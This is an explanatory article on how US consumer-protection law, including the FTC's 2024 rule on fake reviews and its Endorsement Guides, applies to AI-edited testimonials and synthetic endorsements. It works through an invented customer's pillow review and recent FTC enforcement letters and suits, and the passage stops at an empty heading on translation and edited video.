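# AI-altered testimonials and synthetic endorsements: the rules and the cases

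## What a testimonial claims, and what AI can do to it

A testimonial is an advertising message that people will take as the opinion or experience of someone who used the product. Sellers have always edited testimonials, trimming a long letter to its best line or fixing the spelling. Generative AI can make these edits in seconds. It can also merge fifty comments into one, have a computer-generated presenter speak the result, or write praise from a customer who does not exist. Most of the law that applies is older than these tools and depends on what the reader is led to believe. It is difficult to tell when an edit of a real customer's words becomes a fabricated endorsement, and doing so requires careful attention to what the original words convey.

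### Why customers' words sell

Most people believe a customer over the company selling the product, and nearly half see a lack of testimonials or reviews as a reason not to buy, according to *Endorsements and Testimonials*, a shoppers' guide from Truth in Advertising, a US nonprofit that monitors marketing. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a rule against fake reviews, one shopper commented that real feedback was one of the few ways to decide on a purchase without handling the product first. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) includes the comment.

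The customer has used the product and, as far as the reader knows, gains nothing by praising it. This apparent lack of self-interest is why the FTC wants advertisers to disclose any connection with the speaker that would change how people weigh the praise.

An advertiser who runs a testimonial tells the reader five separate things:

1. The speaker exists.
2. The speaker used the product.
3. The speaker had this experience with it.
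4. The speaker holds this opinion of it.
5. The speaker said these words.

Each claim has some support in the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides. The Guides explain how the agency reads the law but are not binding. People presented as "actual consumers" in an ad should be actual consumers, and anyone presented as a user must be a real one. The message must reflect the speaker's honest opinion or experience. The fifth claim is weaker than the others because an ad makes it only when it signals that the wording is exact, for instance with quotation marks.

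Some of a testimonial's claims can be true while others are false. An actor who reads a script on camera does say the words, but the other claims about a satisfied customer may all be false. A genuine customer can describe a real experience and then pretend to be delighted in exchange for a free refill. The distinction between experience and opinion also matters legally. FTC staff read the 2024 rule's ban on false testimonials as covering only misrepresented experience, meaning what happened when the person used the product. Faked opinions are left to the older, general law.

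An ad can mislead even when all five claims are true, because readers tend to assume they would get roughly the same result as the customer. The FTC gives the example of a heat-pump seller who quotes three homeowners who truthfully report monthly savings of $100, $125 and $150, when fewer than a fifth of buyers will save even $100.

### Review, testimonial, endorsement

People use these words loosely, but US law gives them different meanings. A consumer review is an evaluation by a real or purported customer, published on a site or page that collects such evaluations. The review section of a retailer's product page qualifies as such a place, and a star rating without text counts as a review. The FTC explained that a remark in a Reddit thread is not a consumer review because that part of the site is not meant for collecting reviews.

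A testimonial is a kind of endorsement, which is any advertising message that people will attribute to someone other than the advertiser. The Endorsement Guides treat testimonials and endorsements identically. Endorsements include an organisation's seal of approval, or a well-known golfer silently hitting drives with an identifiable brand of ball, but not an obviously fictional scene of two shoppers discussing detergent.

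A review can become an endorsement without any change in its wording. In one of the FTC's examples, a dog owner buys a new food with her own money and writes that the dog's coat is softer and shinier. Posted on an independent review site, without the manufacturer's involvement, this is a review. It becomes an endorsement if she submits it to the manufacturer's own site and the company then selects it for its homepage, even though she is only a customer. A film critic's review also becomes an endorsement when the producer excerpts it in an ad.

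The 2024 rule exempts a business that only hosts reviews, meaning it provides the technical means for consumers to see what others submitted. FTC staff say the exemption stops applying to reviews that the business features in its marketing. A seller that chooses a quotation takes on responsibility for it, and an AI edit made for an ad is an edit to a testimonial even if the text began as a review.

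### The Section 5 tests

The Guides and the rule are based on Section 5 of the FTC Act. That section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, declares unlawful all "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception and unfairness are separate grounds with separate tests.

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement addressed to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. A false or misleading statement that is material in this sense is a material misrepresentation.

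Under this test, the FTC need not show that an edited testimonial actually fooled anyone. It looks at the impression the whole ad makes, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable people could read an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The seller is not responsible for every odd misreading, and the statement cites a 1963 remark about the few misguided people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

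The FTC often needs no survey to show that a claim is material, because it presumes that buyers care about express claims and about any claim concerning health, safety, cost or whether the product works. It is less strict about subjective matters such as taste, feel and smell, and about opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. But an opinion is actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it (the fourth claim above).

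Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC explained in a 1980 letter to two senators that substantial injury usually means lost money and seldom hurt feelings, but that a small harm to many people can be enough. A shopper who sees only the edited version of a comment cannot compare it with the original, which helps show that the injury was not reasonably avoidable. Still, deception fits most altered testimonials better, because the problem is that a buyer believes something false.

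### One comment in five versions

Suppose a customer called Denise, who is invented, as is the pillow, leaves this on a seller's website:

> Ive had this pillow about three weeks. My neck is a bit less stiff in the mornings so thats good. It did smell of chemicals for the first few days tho and I had to air it out. Would probaly buy again.

The seller wants it for an ad and gives it to an AI tool. Depending on the instruction, any of these might come back:

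- Corrected for grammar: "I've had this pillow for about three weeks. My neck is a bit less stiff in the mornings, so that's good. It did smell of chemicals for the first few days, though, and I had to air it out. I would probably buy it again."
- Shortened, without the complaint: "My neck is a bit less stiff in the mornings, so that's good. I would probably buy it again."
- Intensified: "My neck pain is gone! Three weeks with this pillow and I wake up feeling amazing every single day. I'd buy it again in a heartbeat."
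- Merged with three other customers' comments: "I've had this pillow since last winter and it hasn't gone flat. My neck is less stiff in the mornings, it stays cool even in August, and my husband liked it so much that I ordered a second."
- Spoken by an avatar, a computer-generated human figure that depicts no particular real person: a woman in a sunny bedroom says the grammar-corrected text to the camera.

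| Version | Speaker exists | Used the product | Had this experience | Holds this opinion | Said these words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | True | True | True | True | True, apart from small repairs |
| Shortened | True | True | True but incomplete | Doubtful: her reservation has gone | Nearly all hers, with a gap |
| Intensified | True | True | False | False | False |
| Merged | False: no one person is speaking | True of each contributor | False as one person's experience | False as one person's opinion | False |
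| Avatar | False of the woman on screen, true of Denise | True only of Denise | True only of Denise | True only of Denise | Denise wrote them, give or take the repairs; the woman on screen is not her |

The first row assumes that the tool did only what the seller asked. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested that assumption on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. They gave three commercial models each essay, with an expert's feedback on it, and asked for various kinds of revision, including one limited to grammar. Even the grammar edits shifted the meaning. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons"; Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the student's "perhaps". The expert feedback may have led the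 models to make larger changes than a bare request would, and an argumentative essay gives them more to change than four sentences about a pillow. But an editor might also remove small words like "a bit" and "probably", which carry most of the meaning in Denise's comment.

Another experiment suggests that AI polishing weakens a comment's tone more than its positive or negative verdict. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had four small open-weight models polish tweets, requests and online comments, then measured how well a reader could still judge the sender's mood. For every tenth of a message that a model rewrote, the reader lost about 8% of the signal of how polite or rude the sender was, but under 1% of the signal of whether the message was positive or negative. A polished complaint about a smelly pillow would probably still read as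 a complaint, but a calmer one. However, the measure of sentiment had only three classes, so a change from "a bit less stiff" to "less stiff" would be unlikely to register. The choice of tool also matters, since one model changed 10% of the text and another 36% when given the same request to polish it and keep the meaning.

The instructions given to a model can also distort a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a case in which a model added new information to an academic's review of a paper. The prompt had asked only for polishing, but had not told the model to preserve the content. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) simulates hotel guests who ask an AI to improve their drafts and make them fit the star rating they gave. If Denise had given five stars, that request would make her lukewarm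 text more positive. A guest who reads the new draft and posts it has at least adopted the words, whereas Denise may never see the seller's rewrite of her comment.

The shortened version is hard to classify. Nearly every word is Denise's and nothing in it is untrue. But she wrote "probably" right after describing the smell, and without that description a reader can't tell why she hesitated. How much this matters depends on how a buyer would interpret the missing sentence. If a buyer would consider the smell a passing nuisance, it belongs with the subjective matters of smell and feel that the FTC tends to leave alone. A buyer with asthma, however, might see it as a health concern.

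There is little dispute about the facts of the intensified version. Denise exists and owns the pillow, which makes the quotation persuasive, but the software added the recovery and the enthusiasm. This is an AI-laundered testimonial, in which AI changes the meaning of a real customer's words and they are still presented as her own. Her comment was valuable because it was independent of the seller, but the reader now gets the seller's pitch under her name.

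The merged version is a composite testimonial. Every fragment of it may be accurate, including the pillow that has lasted since the winter and the husband who wanted one, but the "I" falsely implies that one person enjoyed all of these benefits. Signing it "Denise R." would make it false about Denise, who has had her pillow for three weeks. In the 2024 rule, the FTC uses "individual" to mean a single human being, but it chose the word to exclude companies' endorsements from the definition and was not ruling on composites.

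The avatar's script is the most faithful of the five, but the person speaking it isn't real. Because AI generated the speaker, this is a synthetic endorsement even though a real customer supplied the text. What viewers believe depends on the staging. A cartoonish presenter who introduces "a comment from Denise" claims much less than a lifelike woman who says "my neck". The avatar's appearance can also add a claim that isn't in the script. If Denise is seventy and has arthritis but the avatar looks about thirty, viewers will form a different idea of whose neck the pillow helped.

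## The US rule on fake reviews and testimonials, and its enforcement

Section 5 prohibited fake testimonials before 2024, but it gave the FTC no quick way to recover money from sellers who used them. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not get refunds for consumers under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which it had used until then to seek them directly in federal court. That left a slower route, in which the FTC had to win an administrative case, wait for any appeal to end, and then prove in a separate federal suit that the seller had been fraudulent or dishonest.

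When a seller breaks a formal FTC rule, the agency can go straight to court and ask for refunds or civil penalties. The FTC counted this among the main benefits of writing a rule on fake reviews and testimonials. That rule, Part 465 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has been in force since 21 October 2024.

The FTC first asked for comments on a rule about fake reviews and testimonials on 8 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time it proposed a text in July 2023, it could cite press reports that generative AI was making fake reviews easier to write. The final rule does not mention AI, but in a footnote to its explanation the FTC wrote that "AI-generated reviews are covered by the final rule". The commissioners adopted the rule unanimously (Gennaro, 2025, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*).

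The main procedural dispute was over the cost of compliance. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association with more than 700 members, challenged the FTC's view that compliance would cost honest businesses little. It relied on two surveys, one answered by 18 members and the other by 19. The hearing officer found too little evidence to show whether the costs would be minimal.

### What the rule bans

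The central provision is § 465.2. It concerns reviews and testimonials that misrepresent any of three things, "expressly or by implication":

1. "That the reviewer or testimonialist exists".
2. That this person "used or otherwise had experience with" the product, service or business.
3. What that experience was.

These match three of the five claims an advertiser makes by running a testimonial. The rule does not cover the other two, which are that the speaker holds the stated opinion and said these exact words. A seller can therefore misquote a customer without breaking the rule, as long as the new wording accurately describes her experience. Misquotation may still be deceptive under Section 5.

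The ban on misrepresented experience matters most for edited testimonials, because the customer is real and did use the product. The Interactive Advertising Bureau argued that the FTC had too little evidence that such misrepresentation was common, which the agency must show before making a rule. In response, the FTC cited past cases in which advertisers published testimonials with false figures for weight loss, earnings or fuel economy. The oldest, from 1979, concerned schools that advertised the jobs their graduates had found.

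Three paragraphs of § 465.2 set out who is liable:

| Paragraph | What the business does | Whose product | What it must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Writes, creates or sells a false review or testimonial | Anyone's | Nothing stated |
| (b) | Buys a false review, or disseminates a false testimonial | Its own, or one it sells | It "knew or should have known" |
| (c) | Procures a false review from insiders or their immediate relatives, for posting on someone else's site | Its own, or one it sells | It "knew or should have known" |

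Because paragraph (a) isn't limited to a business's own products, an advertising agency that makes up a testimonial for a client can be liable under it. FTC staff say the same of public relations firms, review brokers and reputation management companies. Influencers who earn money from endorsements can be liable if they lie about having used a product. Ordinary customers can't be liable for what they write, even if a business paid them.

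The proposed version of paragraph (c) covered any false review that a business procured for another site, and retailers worried that asking customers for reviews would count. The FTC replied that it had meant something narrower, and it limited the final paragraph to reviews from officers, managers, employees and agents, and from their spouses, parents, children and siblings. It also exempted "generalized solicitations" from paragraphs (b) and (c), so a seller may email everyone who bought a pillow and ask for a review. The exemption does not cover a seller who writes only to the customers it believes are happy.

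### Experience, opinion and materiality

Because the rule covers experience but not opinion, it can apply to one sentence of a testimonial and not to the next. In the intensified version of Denise's comment about her pillow, "My neck pain is gone!" reports an event that did not occur, so it misrepresents her experience. "I'd buy it again in a heartbeat" exaggerates how keen she is, and on its own would probably fall outside the rule. "I wake up feeling amazing" is harder to place, since it describes both a physical result and an attitude. An AI rewrite will often change both, and the FTC can use the rule only if it identifies a false statement about the experience. For a testimonial that is merely too enthusiastic, it would have to fall back on Section 5, which is a slower route to a refund.

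A misrepresentation also has to be material, a requirement the FTC added after its July 2023 proposal. That proposal would have banned any review or testimonial by someone who "does not exist". Two trade associations objected that this would cover satire. The FTC doubted that many satirical reviews were at risk, but it accepted that the wording could prohibit speech that deceives nobody, citing virtual influencers (computer-generated characters that promote products on social media) as an example. It therefore rewrote § 465.2 to cover only a review or testimonial that "materially misrepresents" one of the three facts.

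After this change, an invented speaker in a synthetic endorsement is no longer enough for a violation. The ad must also lead people to believe that a real customer is speaking, in a way likely to affect whether they buy. An ad doesn't misrepresent a character's existence if viewers can tell the character is artificial, but the ban applies in full if they take the character for a customer. FTC staff have applied this reasoning to stock avatars.

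One commenter asked whether an endorser who had since died "does not exist" under the provision, and the FTC said it did not read the phrase that way. Sellers may use actors to portray real customers, but another commenter pointed out that a very fit actor could suggest health benefits the customer never had. The FTC agreed that such casting can be deceptive, and its Endorsement Guides already warn against it, but it said § 465.2 was not meant to address it.

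### Creating, disseminating and hosting

According to the FTC, a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake or false review is creating that review and is liable under paragraph (a). The FTC took this position before it finished the rule, in response to a commenter who suggested that a business could evade the ban by having one person dictate a review and another transcribe it, so that the business itself had technically created nothing. A business that edits a testimonial with AI might similarly argue that it didn't write anything, because the customer supplied the comment and the software produced the new wording.

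The FTC hasn't said how this applies to software. But a seller who uses a language model chooses the comment, tells the model what to do with it and decides whether to publish the result. That is more than someone who pays a typist does, so if hiring a typist counts as creating a false review, prompting a model probably should too.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau asked the FTC to confirm that a business does not write or create a review when "a real consumer authors the review". The agency declined, saying that it was unsure what the phrase meant and that paragraph (a) would apply to a business that employed a real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names. So using a real consumer is not a defence in itself. But the FTC gave no test for how much a seller can change a genuine comment before the seller has created a new one.

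Paragraph (b) avoids that difficulty for testimonials because it covers anyone who disseminates one. The FTC gave "disseminate" its everyday meaning, to spread or convey, so a business that puts testimonials on its own website is disseminating them, whoever wrote them. The business cannot say that it merely hosts them, because a testimonial is by definition an advertising message. The FTC contrasted this with a customer who praises a product in a community forum on the seller's site. If the customer has no connection to the company and received no incentive, the remark isn't a testimonial.

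The rule has a hosting exemption for reviews. Paragraphs (b) and (c) do not apply to reviews that appear on a site "as a result of the business merely engaging in consumer review hosting". The rule defines hosting as "providing the technological means" for people to see or hear what customers have submitted to the site.

Amazon asked for a broader definition of hosting that listed moderating and organising reviews, combining them into star ratings and advising customers on how to write them. The FTC refused, partly because some of these activities went beyond the core of hosting and partly because Amazon's list was open-ended. But it said a business can prompt customers for reviews and aggregate their star ratings without losing the exemption. The narrow definition matters when a site publishes AI summaries of its reviews, because no customer submitted the summary.

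The exemption does not cover paragraph (a), so a site that makes up reviews is liable for them wherever they appear. If the pillow seller's software rewrote Denise's comment and published the new version in the review section of the product page, paragraph (b) would not apply, because the seller neither paid for the review nor put it in an ad. The case would depend on whether the rewriting amounted to creating a false review under paragraph (a). If the seller moved the text to its homepage as a testimonial, the FTC could also use paragraph (b) and would not need to settle who created it.

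Some commenters argued that websites were protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. The FTC answered that a business that creates fake reviews is not presenting other people's content, and that a testimonial about the business's own products is advertising.

### What a business must know

Commenters disagreed about how much a business should have to know before it is liable. One industry group called it "an impossible task" to judge whether a customer had described her actual experience, since only she could know. Amazon proposed that a business be liable for reviews it bought only if it "knew or consciously avoided" knowing that they were fake. Consumer Reports wanted no knowledge requirement, because Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't have one.

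The FTC kept the "knew or should have known" standard for paragraphs (b) and (c). It thought it unreasonable to punish a company for publishing a testimonial the company had no reason to doubt. It imposed no general duty to investigate, but said that a business may be liable if it ignores clear warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, mention the wrong product or use unnatural language. Unnatural language is a weaker sign than it used to be because software can now produce fluent prose.

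Another FTC example is closer to AI editing. In a 2023 complaint, the agency alleged that Google had asked radio presenters at iHeartMedia to record testimonials for a smartphone from a standard script, and refused to give them the phone when asked. The FTC concluded that a business supplying the text of a testimonial should have a reasonable basis for believing the text is true of the person giving it. A seller that sends a customer an AI draft to approve is also supplying the text.

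The standard should be easy to meet in many cases of AI editing because the seller has the original comment, whereas a seller who publishes a stranger's exaggerated story may have no way to check it. A seller who rewrote Denise's comment can see that she wrote "a bit less stiff" and not "gone", so it would struggle to claim that it had no reason to know about the difference.

Paragraph (a) does not mention knowledge. On its wording, a seller could break the rule by publishing a testimonial in which an AI tool had invented a result, even if nobody at the company noticed. The FTC has not said whether it would pursue such a case. Models can make this kind of mistake even when asked to correct grammar. In the experiment by Abdulhai, White and colleagues, one grammar edit reversed a student's argument.

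To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must meet a higher standard. It has to show that the defendant knew the conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or that the objective facts fairly imply this knowledge. This standard applies to all three paragraphs, and the agency could not lower it by rule because it comes from the FTC Act. A careless seller might therefore have to compensate customers but pay no penalty.

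The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. It was $51,744 when the FTC adopted the rule. It normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026. Vought (2026) explains in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memo, that the calculation needs price data from October 2025, which a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing.

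A seller could face about $2.65 million in penalties for fifty invented testimonials if a court counted each one as a violation and imposed the maximum. But courts decide how to count violations, and they must weigh factors in the FTC Act that can bring the penalty far below the maximum. Only public authorities can enforce the rule, so neither a competitor nor a customer whose words a seller has altered can sue under it.

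### The rest of the rule

The other sections deal with ways of distorting reviews that don't require anyone to falsify a customer's experience:

- **§ 465.4** bans rewards for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative. Businesses may still reward customers for reviews of any kind.
- **§ 465.5** covers insiders. Officers and managers may not review or endorse their own business without clearly disclosing the connection, and a business may not run testimonials from its employees or agents that hide it.
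- **§ 465.6** bans a business from passing off a website or organisation it controls as an independent source of reviews or opinions about products that include its own.
- **§ 465.7** bans the use of groundless legal threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to suppress reviews. It also bans a seller from implying that the reviews on its site are all or most of those submitted when it is holding back negative ones.
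- **§ 465.8** bans trade in fake followers, views and other signs of social media influence, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that they were fake.

Section 465.3 is empty, because the FTC dropped a proposed ban on reusing reviews of one product for a substantially different one.

The suppression provision does not fit well when a seller uses AI to delete complaints from inside reviews. The rule describes a suppressed review as one that is "not displayable", and a review that loses only its critical sentence stays on the page. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case if the cut had changed the customer's account of her experience.

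### The warning letters

On 22 December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, the FTC announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies. The FTC told each company it had "reason to believe" the company was breaking or had broken the rule, but that this was not a formal determination, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies*. In the template letter, the FTC also reminded recipients of the rule's main bans, including the one on testimonials that misrepresent a reviewer's experience, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule*.

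The FTC did not name the companies in its announcement. The names came out after freedom of information requests, and Near Media's *5-Star Fraud* lists them with the conduct alleged in each letter. They were mostly local or regional businesses:

- **Three personal injury law firms:** Glasheen, Valles & Inderman in Texas, Craig Swapp and Associates in Utah, and Emerson Straw in Florida. The FTC alleged that each had given employees $50, in cash or as a gift card, for every five-star review they obtained from friends or family who had never been clients.
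- **One accountancy firm:** Provident CPAs in Oklahoma, which allegedly took $100 off a customer's fee in exchange for a five-star Google review.
- **Six property managers:** Sandhurst, Weidner, Lincolnshire Apartments, Hilltop Towers, 10 Stars and Allview. The FTC alleged that they had rewarded tenants for high ratings, with offers that ranged from a $10 Starbucks card to a raffle for a 50-inch television.

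The letters to the law firms concern reviews by people with no experience of the business, which is the subject of § 465.2. The other seven concern paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment, which § 465.4 prohibits. Near Media's account does not mention AI in any of the ten cases, and the reviewers would not have needed it, since a tenant who wants $15 off the rent can write a short positive review without help.

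Each company had five business days to name a person responsible for its reviews and describe how it would comply. The FTC also advised the companies to delete offending reviews from their own sites and try to have them removed from sites such as Google and Yelp. Near Media doubts that this will deter anyone, since the companies paid no penalty and got little publicity. It also points out that the companies can no longer plead ignorance of the rule. The FTC must prove knowledge to collect civil penalties, and a letter describing the prohibited conduct would be good evidence of that knowledge.

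### The suits

The FTC had already pleaded the rule in court before it sent the warning letters, although Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls them the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) identifies the case, against Growth Cave, as the only one by 26 December 2025. That suit was mainly about false promises of earnings, but the FTC also alleged that the company had published testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it, which is the conduct that § 465.5 addresses. According to the FTC, the settlement bans the defendants from selling business opportunities and credit repair programs.

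A second suit, filed on 11 May 2026, relies much more on allegations about fake customers. The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued B.E.S.T. GDR, a Chicago-area company that trades as Premium Home Service, and its owner, Yosef Bernath. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) cites Part 465 and Section 5, as well as a financial privacy law and Illinois consumer law. The allegations are still unproven.

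According to the complaint, the company posed online as thousands of local repair businesses. It listed one electrician at the address of a doughnut shop and a heating firm at that of a fountain in a town square. Callers to the local numbers usually reached a representative overseas. The company employed no technicians and typically passed the work to contractors, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The authorities allege that it has deceived well over 100,000 customers since 2018 and taken tens of millions of dollars from them.

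The defendants or people working for them allegedly posted five-star reviews from invented customers to make the businesses look established. Some of these reviews used photographs of real people. "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", who both praised an Illinois electrician, appeared with photographs of a North Carolina professor and a former executive of a Virginia company. Neither name was in the company's customer database. Other supposed customers reviewed several of the invented businesses in different parts of the country at about the same time. The complaint also accuses Bernath and his family of submitting fake reviews themselves.

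If true, these allegations are a plain case of misrepresenting that a reviewer exists. The complaint attributes the reviews to the defendants, their employees or relatives, and others acting for them. The legal theory would be the same if they had used a language model for the text and an image generator for the faces. Penalties may be limited, however, because the complaint dates one of its examples, a review by a "Lance Smith", to around January 2024, nine months before the rule took effect. Section 5 covers conduct from that period, but the rule's civil penalties do not.

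The FTC's October 2026 case against Digital Forensics Corporation may be a third suit under the rule. The Ohio company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. On 12 October, the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the company's activities. The agency alleges that the company collected at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026 for help it did not provide, according to *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (Smalley, 2026). The agency also accuses the company of "deceptive review practices", according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026), a short news report that does not name the rule.

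The phrase could refer to a violation of Part 465 or only of Section 5. The rule was in force for the last 21 months of the alleged scheme, so the FTC could have pleaded it. But the agency doesn't bring every review case under the rule. It accused NextMed, a telehealth company, of using fake reviews to sell weight-loss programs, and according to DLA Piper, it did not plead the rule in that case. It is therefore too early to count Digital Forensics as a suit under Part 465.

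No known case under the rule has depended on whether AI altered a real customer's words. The FTC's one case about an AI review-writing tool, against Rytr, began before the rule took effect, and the agency set aside the resulting order on the day it announced the warning letters.

Altered testimonials would also be harder to detect than the fakes in the Premium Home Service case. Investigators there could search the customer database for "Rory Kendall" and find nobody, but the pillow seller's records would show Denise and her order. To prove that the seller had misrepresented her experience, investigators would need her original comment or her own account.

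## Rewriting one customer's words

If investigators do obtain Denise's original comment, they have to decide how much the advertised version can differ from it. Under the 2024 rule, the only question is whether the new text misstates her experience, but the Endorsement Guides contain a test written for reworded testimonials. It predates generative AI and covers her opinion as well as her experience.

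### The test for rewording

Under § 255.1(b) of the FTC's Guides, an advertiser may paraphrase an endorser. The ad must use the endorser's exact words only if it indicates that it is quoting them, "such as through the use of quotation marks". But the advertiser may not take the endorsement out of context or reword it "so as to distort in any way the endorser's opinion or experience".

The reference to quotation marks dates from 2023. An earlier draft required exact words whenever an ad presented an endorsement as a quotation, and one commenter found this confusing, according to the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the notice that introduced the current text. The ban on distortion is older and appears in the same words in the previous version, which is still available in LegalFix's *§ 255.1*.

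The FTC illustrates the test with a film producer who excerpts a critic's review in an ad. The ad is deceptive if the excerpt does not "fairly reflect" the substance of the review, whether the producer altered the critic's words or only selected from them. A seller can therefore distort a comment just by cutting it, and the number of words changed does not determine whether the ad is deceptive.

Departing from the Guides is not in itself illegal, despite the absolute wording of "in any way." Under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that the ad was likely to mislead reasonable buyers about something material. A seller who changes "nice colour" to "lovely colour" has slightly distorted Denise's opinion but probably faces little legal risk. A similar change to what she wrote about her neck is riskier, because the FTC presumes that health claims matter to buyers.

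Under § 255.2(d) of the Guides, advertisers also should not edit reviews of their products in ways that distort what customers think, even if the reviews are not endorsements. If the pillow seller rewrote Denise's comment in the review section of its product page, the FTC could apply the Guides without deciding whether the seller had "created" a false review under the 2024 rule.

### When a true result is not a typical one

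Readers also draw conclusions about the product from a testimonial, and § 255.2 deals with two of them.

One claim a testimonial makes is that the product works. A seller who quotes a customer on a product's performance needs the same evidence as if the seller had made the claim itself. Some claims require scientific evidence, and the FTC does not accept testimonials as scientific evidence.

A testimonial about "a central or key attribute of the product" also implies that buyers will generally get the same result as the customer. A seller who cannot prove this should clearly disclose what buyers can generally expect. The FTC's running example is a fictional diet shake whose user says she lost 50 pounds in six months. If women typically lose 15 pounds in that time, the ad should say so. A range of "between 10 and 50 pounds" is too broad to be useful, and an average is misleading if a few exceptional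 dieters have pulled it up.

The FTC tested ads carrying the disclaimer "Results not typical" and a more strongly worded one, and neither adequately reduced the impression that the results were representative. Testimonials about matters of taste need no such disclosure, because three people praising a film as they leave a cinema do not imply that most people will like it.

Another version of the diet example shows how an AI summary could make a testimonial misleading. A user went from 250 pounds to 140 in six months by drinking two shakes a day, eating only raw vegetables and exercising for six hours daily. An ad that includes all these details is unlikely to make ordinary dieters expect the same result. But if the advertiser says only that the user lost 110 pounds with the shakes "together with diet and exercise", the FTC considers the description inadequate. A language model asked to shorten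 the story might well choose that phrase, which is accurate but omits the details readers need to understand that they shouldn't expect this result.

### The corrected, shortened and intensified versions

The grammar-corrected version of Denise's comment passes the rewording test because it keeps "a bit", "probably" and the mention of the smell. It is not quite exact as a quotation, since she wrote "probaly" and "tho", and the Guides do not address corrected spelling. But corrections to spelling and punctuation would not change which pillow anyone buys, so the difference is not material. The seller still has to read what the tool produced, because dropping "a bit" would make the quotation inexact in a way that could matter.

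Even the corrected version may need support under § 255.2. If the seller markets the pillow as relief for stiff necks, stiffness is a key attribute, and buyers will expect the small improvement Denise describes. The seller then needs evidence that the pillow reduces stiffness and that users generally get about that much relief. The seller would need the same evidence to use her comment with its misspellings intact.

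The shortened version reads: "My neck is a bit less stiff in the mornings, so that's good. I would probably buy it again." The film critic example is the closest guide. In substance, Denise said that the pillow helped a little, that it smelled for a while, and that she would probably buy it again. The seller could argue that the cut preserves her verdict, since the smell faded and she would probably buy the pillow again anyway. But she reached that verdict after weighing the smell, which the ad leaves out. This objection is strong if the ad promotes the pillow's natural materials or suitability for people with allergies, and weaker if it promotes only neck support.

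The cut also removes "three weeks", so readers can't tell how long the relief has lasted. The FTC treats time as part of a result. For example, its suggested disclosure for "I lost 50 pounds in 6 months" differs from the one for "I lost 50 pounds". An ellipsis would show readers that something is missing but not what. The seller could lower its risk by cutting the quote further, to "My neck is a bit less stiff in the mornings". The seller would then be reporting one result without presenting it as her overall opinion.

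The intensified version misrepresents both the customer's experience and her opinion. Even "I'd buy it again in a heartbeat", which § 465.2 probably does not cover, distorts her opinion and so conflicts with the Guides. FTC staff write in their FAQ on the Guides that someone who found a product mediocre cannot call it "good or terrific". Removing the quotation marks would not help, because the ban on distortion applies to paraphrases too.

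The seller also needs stronger evidence for the intensified version, because the seller now has to show that the pillow generally eliminates neck pain. If the seller found another customer whose pain really had vanished, it could quote her accurately, but it would still have to disclose what most buyers experience.

### Quotation marks, names and photographs

A seller who wants more freedom with wording can write in its own voice: "Denise told us that her neck is a bit less stiff in the mornings." This describes her experience without claiming to repeat her words. If the seller uses quotation marks, it also claims that the words are hers. "It takes the edge off my morning stiffness" is a fair paraphrase of Denise, but presenting it as a quotation misquotes her. The FTC might struggle to show that such a misquotation is material, because a buyer who relied on it would have an accurate idea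 of her experience.

The FTC gives quotation marks as an example of how an ad can present a testimonial as the customer's exact words. A heading such as "In their own words" also does this, and a first-person sentence in a speech bubble above a customer's name and five stars probably does too.

Even without a name, an ad that attributes praise to "one happy customer" is an endorsement if readers take it as a customer's view. Naming the customer makes the attribution more persuasive and gives her rights of her own. California lets people recover at least $750 or their actual damages from an advertiser who knowingly uses their name or photograph without consent, according to Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews*. New York requires written consent. In these states, Denise might be able to sue over the use of her name.

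A photograph can make a testimonial misleading even when the text is accurate, because readers may draw conclusions from it about the customer's age, weight or skin.

### Translation and edited video

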